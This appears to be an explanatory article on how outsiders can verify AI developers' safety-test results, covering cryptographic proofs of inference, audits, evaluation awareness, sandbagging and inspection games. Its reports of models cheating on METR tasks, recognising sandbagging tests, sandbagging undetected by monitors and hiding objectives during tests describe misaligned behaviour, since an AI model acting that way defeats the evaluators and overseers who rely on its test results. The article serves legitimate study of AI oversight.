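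A developer can't hold a back-and-forth exchange with every customer, so it normally computes the challenges itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. If a selective audit chose its sample this way, the developer could redraw the sample until it missed every false entry. The developer can also keep retrying a false proof, but each attempt is far less likely to succeed. Solberg puts the error of Sable's protocol at about 1 in 2^103 under standard assumptions about hash functions, so a cheating developer would need something like 10^31 attempts.

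### Whole numbers, tables and wrap-around

This kind of proof establishes exact relations between whole numbers. Ordinary floating-point results depend on the order of addition, so Solberg defines an integer version of the model in which every rounding and token choice has exactly one correct result. The inputs to matrix products are 8-bit integers. For functions such as exponentials, a fixed table lists every permitted input-output pair, and the developer proves that each pair it used appears in the table.

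The arithmetic in the proof wraps around at a prime number, as hours do on a clock. If the prime were 7, 3 + 6 would equal 2, and a developer could present 2 as the correct sum. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because GPUs handle numbers of that size quickly, but some sums inside a large model can reach about a billion. Solberg therefore limits the numbers in each operation and proves that none of the relations in the proof can wrap around.

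These limits are easy to get wrong. In one test, Solberg forged a proof that changed every token a small model generated. Sable rejected it, but would have accepted it if one rule had been written slightly differently. Counting the table lookups can also go wrong, because a false pair used a number of times equal to the prime would count as unused. A text of 16,384 tokens requires about 700 billion lookups in a model with 32 billion weights, so Sable splits them into groups of at most about a billion, which is fewer than the prime.

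Producing the proof takes much longer than running the model. Xia and colleagues point out that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit multiplication, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value, not just the weights. For the same 16,384-token text, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers, nearly 20 times the number of weights in the model, and has to encode and hash them all.

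### Early proofs of test results

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to unverifiable test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. In their system, the developer converts the model into a list of arithmetic operations, runs it on the test questions, makes a proof for each answer and bundles the proofs together. Each proof includes the same hash of the weights, so anyone can confirm that a single model produced all the answers and then compute the score. A customer who later doubts an answer can demand a proof that it came from a model with that hash.

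For a small model that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test took up less than 100 megabytes. Language models were much harder because every new token needed its own proof. South and colleagues demonstrated the method only on small ones modelled on GPT-2.

They also describe a way to keep the answers private, using an additional proof that takes the individual proofs as input and reveals only the final score. This would suit the refusal test, since some of the 588 answers that were not refusals may be dangerous to publish. But if a second language model labels the answers, the developer also has to prove what that model did, or let someone it trusts read the answers and check the labels.

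The first proofs for models with billions of weights date from the same year. According to Xia and colleagues, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 2,048-token text through a model with 13 billion weights. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Solberg notes that zkLLM approximated functions such as exponentials without specifying the exact integer model that a server should run. A customer could therefore learn that the developer had run a computation close to the advertised model's, but not necessarily the one that produced the answer.

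### Sable

Solberg works for MoonMath.ai and published Sable in November 2026. The main test used Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Proving the model's computation on a 4,096-token text took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the computations they covered, so running the model on the same text would take about two seconds.

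Four texts of 4,096 tokens each took a total of 253 seconds. A single text of 16,384 tokens, the same combined length, took 398 seconds because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows faster than the length.

A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including every generated token and where the model stopped. If the temperature is above zero, the proof also covers the random draws, which use a seed that the server can't choose. A developer therefore can't cut an answer short or generate ten answers and keep the safest.

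The proof takes up 134.8 MiB, and a single processor core checks it in about 19 seconds. But each proof reveals some values computed from the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. With one proof per prompt, the refusal test alone would require more than half that many.

Sable is therefore meant for models with public weights. But a verifier with a suitable GPU could repeat the computation in about two seconds, which is faster than checking the proof. For now, the proof mainly helps people without such a GPU. Solberg plans to add another layer of proofs that would hide the weights and make the result much smaller.

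The conversion to integers also changes the model. On passages from Wikipedia, the integer version and the original 16-bit model had the same top choice for the next token at 86.3% of positions. Ordinary compression also causes some disagreement, but less. For Qwen3-32B, a similar model, a common 8-bit format agreed with the original 94.8% of the time, compared with 82.4% for Sable's version.

These differences lowered two Qwen3 models' scores on exam questions and school mathematics by at most 1.7 percentage points. But they also changed how answers began. On the mathematics test, the integer version of Qwen3-32B opened 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. The opening words of an answer often determine whether it is a refusal, so a developer shouldn't assume that a refusal rate of 94.12% would stay the same after the conversion. It should run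 the refusal test on the integer version and give customers that same version.

The integer version is not especially slow to serve. Solberg compared it with an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B running in SGLang. With one request at a time, the integer version generated tokens slightly faster. With 32 requests, it generated them at 79% of the SGLang version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. The integer version also returns the same answer whatever else is in the batch, so a verifier with the weights could re-run it exactly without a log of batch sizes.

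### FlashProve

In the same month, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released a proof system called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't check which model answered them. A routing service might have substituted another model to save money, or an attacker might have tampered with the reply. A FlashProve proof shows that the response came from the committed model, without revealing the weights.

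*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. On one H100 GPU, FlashProve processed about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 MB, and checking it took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

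An earlier open-source system, VerInf, also proved computations by Llama 4 Maverick. According to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report, VerInf took about 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, and the 93.6 GB proof took another 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a much less powerful machine, a single DGX Spark, so the comparison exaggerates FlashProve's advantage in speed. Proof size does not depend on the machine, and VerInf's proof was about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's.

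Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes. The commitment can serve only a limited number of proofs because it has to keep the weights hidden, but the limit is about 16 million requests.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the figure of 110 tokens per second comes from proving 24 requests together, which takes about 221 seconds. A single request runs at 17.41 tokens per second, so 1,024 tokens take about a minute. The speed counts all the text the model processes, most of which may be the prompt. Solberg notes that, by default, each proof checks only one new token, the model's top choice after the given text, so a batch of 24 proofs verifies 24 new tokens.

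An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random draws, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. If the developer ran the refusal test at a temperature of 1.0, these proofs would not stop the developer from generating several answers to each prompt and keeping a refusal.

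Requests can be no longer than 1,024 tokens. This is enough for most refusal prompts but far too short for a test in which a model uses tools for hours. A proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. These multiples aren't directly comparable with Sable's 41 to 50, because the models, chips and serving software all differed.

The verifier also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and hides the weights. They wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and both gave the same result on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by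 hand. The summary of Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes the release as "intermediate progress", which seems fair because FlashProve can hide the weights of a very large model but can't yet cover a long conversation or a random draw.

### Lighter proofs that check random parts

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to proving an integer version of a model when customers get answers from the floating-point version. The two versions sometimes choose different tokens, so an honest company would sometimes fail to prove its own answer. Each failure would also leak a little information about the hidden computation.

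Sable solves this by serving the integer version. Song, an independent researcher with no stated connection to Anthropic, instead leaves the served model unchanged. While the model runs, the server records its intermediate results. After the answer is finished, the developer commits to these records and proves that randomly selected steps were correct to within rounding error. Each check starts from the recorded inputs to that step, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next. In tests on five models, the tolerances caused no false alarms in about 3.8 million checks.

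The number of steps to prove depends on how much cheating the verifier will tolerate. At Song's default threshold, the proof is meant to catch a developer that gets at least half of the computation wrong or picks at least half of the tokens improperly. Each randomly chosen step then has at least an even chance of exposing the problem. Seven steps would be enough for 99% confidence, but the developer computes the random selection from its own commitment and can keep trying new commitments. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, which raises the requirement to 105 steps in each of three categories, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 steps and about 6.6 times as much proving work. If an outside source supplies the randomness, 153 steps are enough at the default threshold, though with a less demanding error target.

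A threshold of one half is reasonable for catching a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, because the substitution affects nearly every step. It is poorly suited to the refusal test, because a developer could force the first token of an answer to be "Sorry" and let the model continue normally. Only one token in 140 would break the rules, and Song says the system does not protect against small changes of this kind.

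These proofs are also still slow to produce. A 153-step proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU. The proof is small, at 8 MiB, and the fastest checking program takes about 10 milliseconds to check a proof of that size. Song has not yet proved that this version of the system hides everything it should.

### Selective audits and live checks compared

The table compares a selective audit that uses re-runs with a live check that proves every output in full.

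| | Selective audit | Live cryptographic check |
|---|---|---|
| When an error comes to light | During the audit, which may be weeks after the test | When the proof arrives, usually minutes after the answer |
| Share of outputs covered | The sample, such as 72 of 10,000 | Every output with a proof |
| Who needs the weights | The developer and whoever does the re-runs | Only the developer |
| What the verifier must trust | The machines used for the re-runs, the randomness of the sample and the completeness of the record | The cryptography, the checking program and the conversion to integers |
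| Whether the served model must change | No, if the developer records the run conditions | Yes for Sable and FlashProve, because they prove an integer version |
| What happens on failure | The two sides look for the first step where their results differ | The verifier rejects the output and asks for an explanation or a new proof |

A live check is much better than a selective audit at catching rare errors, such as a single nerve-agent recipe relabelled as a refusal. If every answer and label required a full proof, the false label would have no valid one.

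A failed re-run is easier to investigate because the verifier can see which token changed. The verifier learns much less about the cause from a failed proof, especially when the system is designed to keep the computation secret. However, the developer can't blame a failed proof on numbers being added in a different order.

A proof can still be missing for an innocent reason, such as a server crash or an unusual prompt that pushes a number outside the range the integer model allows. Solberg looked for such prompts in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, and found none. Song's target is for an honest service to fail on at most about one response in a million. If developers met that target, a missing proof would be much stronger grounds for suspicion than a mismatch between two different GPUs. The rules would also have to set a deadline, because otherwise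 a developer could claim that a missing proof was just late.

### Late proofs and proofs on demand

In a "live" check, customers will usually have read the answer before the proof is ready. Sable takes about a minute and a half for 4,096 tokens, and a batch of 24 FlashProve requests takes nearly four minutes. The server saves the information it needs for the proof during the run, returns the answer immediately and produces the proof afterwards, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove".

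The delay hardly matters for a safety test, since nobody acts on the result until the test is finished. It matters more if the model is about to transfer money or delete files, because a proof that arrives four minutes later can only show that something went wrong. The customer could then wait for the proof before letting the model act.

The developer doesn't have to prove every output. South and colleagues suggest that customers could demand proofs at random or for suspicious answers, and perhaps pay for them. This combines the cryptographic check with a selective audit. In the refusal test, the developer would commit to the weights and all 10,000 entries, the verifier would draw 72 of them, and the developer would supply proofs for those 72. The verifier would be as likely to find a false entry as with exact re-runs, without receiving the weights.

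Proving a sample of steps in every answer protects against different kinds of cheating than fully proving a sample of answers. With Song's method, which samples steps, a company that served a much cheaper model for even one answer would run a high risk of exposure, but it might get away with changing a few tokens in every answer. Fully proving 72 of 10,000 answers would expose even one altered token in those 72, provided that the proofs cover every token and random draw, but the other 9,928 would go unchecked.

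The developer has to plan for sampled proofs before it runs the test. If it generates the 10,000 answers with the ordinary 16-bit model and converts the model to integers only when the verifier asks for proofs, many honestly reported answers will fail the check. The top token in Sable's integer version differed from the original's at roughly one position in seven, so a 140-token answer would rarely match in full.

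## What does an exact match leave unproved?

Suppose a verifier re-runs all 10,000 prompts of the refusal test, and every token and label matches the record. In that case, the developer did run the test it described and reported the result accurately. But suppose that in 300 cases the model hit its token limit before writing an answer, and the judge model labelled the empty responses as refusals. The re-run uses the same limit and judge, so it returns the same 300 empty responses and 94.12% result. A cryptographic proof would confirm these results too. Somebody has to read the responses to notice the problem.

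### Scoring errors and shortcuts

METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 roughly halved after human reviewers noticed that the model had taken shortcuts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation runs each task six times, and language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs before METR settles the scores. The final estimate therefore depends partly on human judgement, which nobody can check by re-running the model.

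That judgement can matter more than anything the model does. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time, in three ways:

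| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures come from the same runs, so replaying every run perfectly would support each of them equally. METR considers none of them a robust measurement, and its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. METR published all three, which is probably the best an evaluator can do, because readers can see how much the result depends on the choice.

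Re-running an analysis also repeats any mistakes in its statistics. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its measurements. Anyone who had repeated the analysis on the same data before then would have got the same wrong numbers.

The newest models may need less correction for cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models cheat far less on complex tasks. This is good news if the models have stopped cheating, but they may only have become better at recognising when someone is watching.

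### Tests that the model recognises

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that a high score on a test might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. Answering wrongly on purpose to avoid such consequences is called sandbagging. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly on the main test of this kind, although the set-up rewarded a score below 50%.

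Apollo also read the model's written reasoning. In 52% of these samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, and in some the model explicitly called it a sandbagging test. In the same test without the incentive, the figure was 0%. So the model may have no inclination to sandbag, or it may have recognized the test and given the answers it thought the testers wanted. A re-run would reproduce the answers and reasoning in either case.

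A model's awareness of being tested sometimes makes a test almost useless. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, its list of assessments. Ivanov says in a forum post that Apollo mentioned the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason.

GPT-5.6 Sol voiced less awareness of being tested, but Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the awareness could be "less visible to evaluators". OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to, could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without its monitors detecting it.

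METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. A few months later, OpenAI reported such a drop. Prompted by an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it had built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI soon added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. An exact re-run could confirm the 0%, but it would not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

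The most promising remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write the final reply and labelled the results automatically. Tests built from real users' messages should be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that traffic changes over time and that it can't faithfully reconstruct every context. The method is also weakest for the rare dangers that matter most, such as nerve agents, because few ordinary conversations involve them. The conversations are private, so OpenAI can't simply publish them for outsiders to re-run.

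### Tests that don't push the model hard enough

A model that fails a hacking test may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped it too early. In a simulated network attack run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token limit can change a headline figure. On the institute's narrower hacking tasks, the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A low limit affects the longest tasks most because they need the most tokens. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

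A verifier who repeated the low-budget test exactly would get 2 hours again. UK AISI recommends publishing scores at a range of budgets and treating the result as a lower bound if the score is still rising at the largest one. These scores can also show that the budget was large enough, as on the medical benchmark HealthBench, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

Refusal tests have a similar weakness, because real attackers try more than plain requests. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single method that got harmful content from the model on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. A model could refuse 94.12% of plain prompts and almost none of them once a jailbreak is added. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented UK AISI from verifying the final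 set-up, so readers had only OpenAI's account of how well it worked against this jailbreak.

### Prompts the model has seen before

If the developer trained the model on the 10,000 test prompts, even by accident, the model may have learned to refuse those prompts without becoming much safer in general. An exact re-run does not reveal this contamination. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can recite details of a task before solving it.

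A verifier with access to the model could write 1,000 new prompts on the same subjects. If the model refused only 80% of these, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop from 94.12%, because the standard error of the new figure would be about 1.3 percentage points. The old prompts might have leaked into the training data or been easier to recognise as harmful. In either case, 94.12% would be a poor guide to how the model responds to new requests.

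Even an uncontaminated score may support only a narrow claim. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They conclude that a high score shows that a model can answer such questions, but largely fails to support the claim that it can reason at graduate level in general. Similarly, if all the prompts were in English, the refusal rate would be weak evidence of how the model responds to requests in Swahili.

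### Publishing the best of many runs

If every response were an independent draw, the best of ten runs of the refusal test would beat the average by about 36 refusals, or 0.36 percentage points. A developer can gain much more by choosing among versions of the test. In Larsen's data, refusal rates differed by 3.8 points when two judge models scored the same responses. The developer could try several judges, keep the one with the highest refusal rate and still produce a record that a re-run would match exactly.

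It is hard to say how often this happens. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes weak incentives to report negative findings and gives early results from a check of ten alignment papers. One paper met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but they suggest that independent checks are uncommon.

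The developer can commit to the test plan in advance and log every run, including abandoned ones. The plan also has to fix the judge and the formula for the published figure, because the developer could otherwise choose either one to get a flattering result. Even then, a rehearsal on another machine would not appear in the log. The developer could use rehearsals to decide which judge to put in the plan, even if the verifier supplies the seeds, so it would be safer for the verifier to choose the judge as well.

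Verifiers can be selective too. Someone who wants to embarrass a company can keep trying new settings until the model fails. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose rules that bind both sides. An independent body would set minimum pass marks in advance, and the verifier would get a fixed computing budget and publish the outcome whatever it is.

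### Can behavioural tests rule out hidden aims?

These rules are part of a larger argument. Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, think that better behavioural tests can't support the most serious safety claims, however well people run them. They reason as follows:

1. Laws and guidelines increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, resists loss of control and has limited capacity for catastrophe.
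2. Most of the available evidence is behavioural, meaning that testers give the model inputs and examine its outputs.
3. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one.
4. The record therefore can't show which kind of model it is.

They accept behavioural tests for other purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has an ability. One success is enough to show that a model can write a working exploit, but showing that it has no hidden objective would require knowing how it behaves on inputs nobody has tried.

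*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the same argument and includes a demonstration. Its researchers set up a Llama-3 model that standard tests couldn't distinguish from a well-behaved one, but that followed a different policy when it detected no signs of a test. This shows that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one.

The third step is correct for a model that hides its objective perfectly, but real models may sometimes reveal theirs. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If half of all test programmes would expose such a model, and a model without a hidden objective always passes, a pass lowers the reader's estimate to about 5%. If only 1% would expose it, the estimate barely moves, to 9.9%. Behavioural tests are therefore evidence as long as models can't reliably recognise them.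 Apollo's results suggest that this condition is getting harder to meet, so Seth and Sankarapu are right to worry, but tests that "cannot verify" a claim can still provide some support for it.

They propose looking inside the model. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They would combine probes with experiments that alter parts of the model to see whether its refusals depend on them, and with comparisons of the model before and after safety training. A verifier would reproduce all three inside a secure enclave.

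A probe that detects known kinds of deception may also miss a new kind, and a 1% error rate is a serious problem when deception is rare. If 10 of 10,000 responses were deceptive, a probe with that error rate would flag about 100 honest responses along with those 10. Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their plan to be that it risks replacing one fragile kind of evidence with another. They reply that three independent methods are less likely to fail together, and that if the methods prove unreliable, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

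The pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can test on fresh examples, such as the claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The claim that a model has no hidden objectives can't be tested this way, so even a successful pilot would leave open the question that motivates the paper.

How much the laws demand is also debatable. Seth and Sankarapu surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents but checked only four against the original text, and they acknowledge that a developer may be able to comply using documents it writes itself. They describe a mismatch between the access that the accepted evidence seems to require and the access that verifiers have. They say they would substantially revise their view if behavioural tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely before release, without examining a model's internals.

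### Changing the inputs

A verifier who can run the model can change the developer's test rather than repeat it, for example by swapping the judge, raising the token budget, adding a jailbreak or removing the clues that make a prompt look like a test. Apollo got its comparison between 52% and 0% by changing one condition in this way.

A reviewer can't do anything similar with testimony. They can ask the developer follow-up questions, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), obtaining further evidence from Anthropic in writing and verbally. But the answers are more testimony. A cryptographic proof doesn't help by itself either, because it covers only the inputs that the developer ran.

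Outsiders have used METR's published data to re-run its analysis under different assumptions. METR treats the time people take to complete each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times. The rate at which time horizons double from one generation of models to the next changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts.

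Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian does not claim that METR miscalculated, and repeating METR's calculation would not have revealed this result.

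Verifiers can vary only the parts of a measurement they have access to. ErnestScribbler suspected that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling rate, but couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### What outsiders still have to take on trust

Some facts about a model's training leave no reliable trace in its weights or outputs, so nobody can confirm them by re-running the finished model. For example, METR trusted OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol partly because OpenAI had not trained against the model's written reasoning. Such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. An outsider could in principle replay the training to check that OpenAI avoided this, but OpenAI would have to open its entire training record.

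METR also relied on questionnaire answers and reports of internal incidents from OpenAI. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Anthropic's internal practices are similarly hard to check. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this material could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's account of it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access and worked only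 from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it redacted nothing.

Intentions are even harder to prove. A log might show that the developer abandoned a refusal test after 2,000 prompts, but not whether this was because a server had failed or because somebody disliked the early results. The people who made the decision, and perhaps a few colleagues, know the reason. Outsiders can compare their accounts with each other and with emails, as a court would.

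Opinions about risk can also look like measurements. Anthropic supported part of its February 2026 risk report with a survey of how its staff used its model. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Even if an auditor recomputed the survey's results exactly, they would still only summarize what some employees believed.

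Finally, somebody has to decide whether 588 failures in 10,000 are few enough. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to build safety margins into such decisions, to allow for the limits of their risk assessments (Apollo Research, 2026). A developer can state what margin it chose, who approved it and why. Whether the margin is wide enough depends on how much risk people should have to bear, and the people at risk may reasonably disagree with the developer even if they accept every number in its report.

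## When is verification worth its cost?

Checking a figure such as 94.12% takes computing time, skilled staff and often a negotiation over access, so verifiers can't check everything. A check is worth making when

chance that the claim is false × chance of detecting it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a company wants to build a public chatbot on the model because of its refusal rate. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the true rate is only 90%, in which case signing the contract would cost it $200,000. An audit of 72 re-runs would detect a rate that low about 95% of the time, so the audit is worth 0.05 × 0.95 × $200,000, or $9,500. The company should pay $2,000 for it but not $20,000. Another 72 re-runs would raise the chance of detection to 99.8%, which is worth only about $460 more.

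The chance that a claim is false is usually a guess, but a rough guess may be good enough. Here the $2,000 audit would still be worthwhile even if the company had overestimated that chance by a factor of four. The loss avoided is easier to get wrong, because it includes only what someone could still prevent after learning the truth. If the company has already signed a contract it can't leave, the audit saves it nothing.

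### How few re-runs can deter a false report?

This rule counts only the false claims that a check exposes, but checks can also deter developers from making false claims. Let G be the developer's gain from a false report, F the penalty if the verifier exposes it, and P the chance of exposure. The developer's average net gain from lying is G − P × F, which is negative once P exceeds G/F.

If the gain is $1 million and the penalty is $4 million, G/F is 0.25. With a true refusal rate of 90%, at least 4.12% of the entries would be false, and by the usual detection formula seven random re-runs would have a 25.5% chance of including a false entry. That is just above G/F, so seven re-runs are enough to make the lie unprofitable. They would still miss it about three times in four, so a clean result is only weak evidence that this particular report is true. The re-runs deter only a developer that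 knows about them in advance.

The calculation assumes that the developer keeps its gain after exposure, always pays the penalty, and cares only about its average profit. It also assumes that the verifier never accuses an honest developer. Changing these assumptions changes the number of re-runs:

| Situation, with G/F = 0.25 | Chance of exposure must exceed | Re-runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 25% | 7 |
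| The developer loses its gain if exposed | 20% | 6 |
| The verifier wrongly accuses 5% of honest developers, who pay the same penalty | 30% | 9 |
| Only half of exposures lead to a penalty | 50% | 17 |
| Only a quarter of exposures lead to a penalty | 100% | No number is enough |

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) analyses a state that breaks an arms-control treaty and loses its gain if inspectors find out. The probability of detection needed to deter cheating is then G/(G + F), where G is the gain and F is the penalty, instead of G/F. The two thresholds are close when the penalty is four times the gain (20% and 25%), but the difference grows as the gain rises relative to the penalty. If G equals F, a developer that keeps its gain never loses money on average by lying, but one that must give it up does once exposure is more likely than not. A regulator that can't raise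 the fine could therefore still deter false reports by making the developer refund customers or withdraw the model.

A developer's attitude to risk also affects whether it reports honestly. Fear of a scandal may keep it honest even when lying would be profitable on average. But a developer that will go bankrupt without a good result may lie even when the odds are poor, especially as a bankrupt company can't pay much of a fine.

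Seven re-runs may also be far too few if a small lie is enough to secure the whole gain. Suppose a customer insists on a refusal rate of at least 94% and the true rate is 93.9%. The developer needs only ten false labels to win the contract, and the verifier needs 284 re-runs for a 25% chance of finding one. If the gain instead rises steadily with the number of false labels, an audit that deters the developer from falsifying 412 labels also deters it from falsifying fewer.

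A verifier responsible for many reports can re-run seven entries from each, or 72 entries from a randomly chosen 27% of them, with about the same chance of exposure. The second option averages 19 re-runs per report across all reports, nearly three times as many, but requires access for only about a quarter of them. With secret weights, arranging access usually costs far more than the re-runs, so fewer and deeper audits are probably cheaper.

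### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied similar problems since the 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the American research organisation RAND, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. The memorandum allowed for the other side tampering with the collection from which the inspector samples, as a developer would by deleting harmful answers before committing to its record.

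Avenhaus's simplest example is ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but pays a fine if inspected. Riding without a ticket costs the same on average as buying one when the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors should check 5% of passengers.

Some passengers still ride without paying in this model. If everyone paid, the inspectors would have no reason to check anyone, and passengers would then have no reason to pay. The two sides settle where the share of fare dodgers equals the cost of one check divided by the fine. With a €60 fine, a €1.50 check would leave 2.5% of passengers without tickets. At that rate, the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors.

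Munich's actual rate of checks roughly fitted the theory, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. AI verifiers would have the same problem if a developer could predict which claims they would check.

A verifier that decides case by case whether to check will be tempted to save money by skipping checks whenever developers seem honest. It can avoid this by committing to a policy in advance, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls leadership. In Avenhaus's arms-control model with false alarms, the state sometimes cheats if the inspector can skip inspections, but obeys the treaty if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces beforehand how strict the test will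 be. For AI, a law or contract could fix the audit rate and sample size, while the verifier keeps secret which entries it will check until the developer has committed to its record.

### Checking only some kinds of report

Economists reached a related result while trying to explain ordinary loans. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a borrower whose uncertain income others can see only by paying for an audit. Under the best contract, the borrower pays a fixed sum if the income is high enough, and is audited only after reporting that it was too low to pay. This resembles bankruptcy. It also explains why insurance policies have deductibles, since verifying small losses isn't worth the cost.

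Verifiers can save their effort for reports that benefit the developer, just as a lender doesn't need to check on a borrower who pays in full and so has no reason to lie. A claim that the model refused 94.12% of harmful prompts may help the developer win customers or permission to release the model. If the developer instead reports that the model refused only 60% and needs stronger safeguards, verifiers can usually accept the report without checking it. But a company might exaggerate a danger to advertise how capable its model is, so verifiers have to ask what the developer would gain if the report were false.

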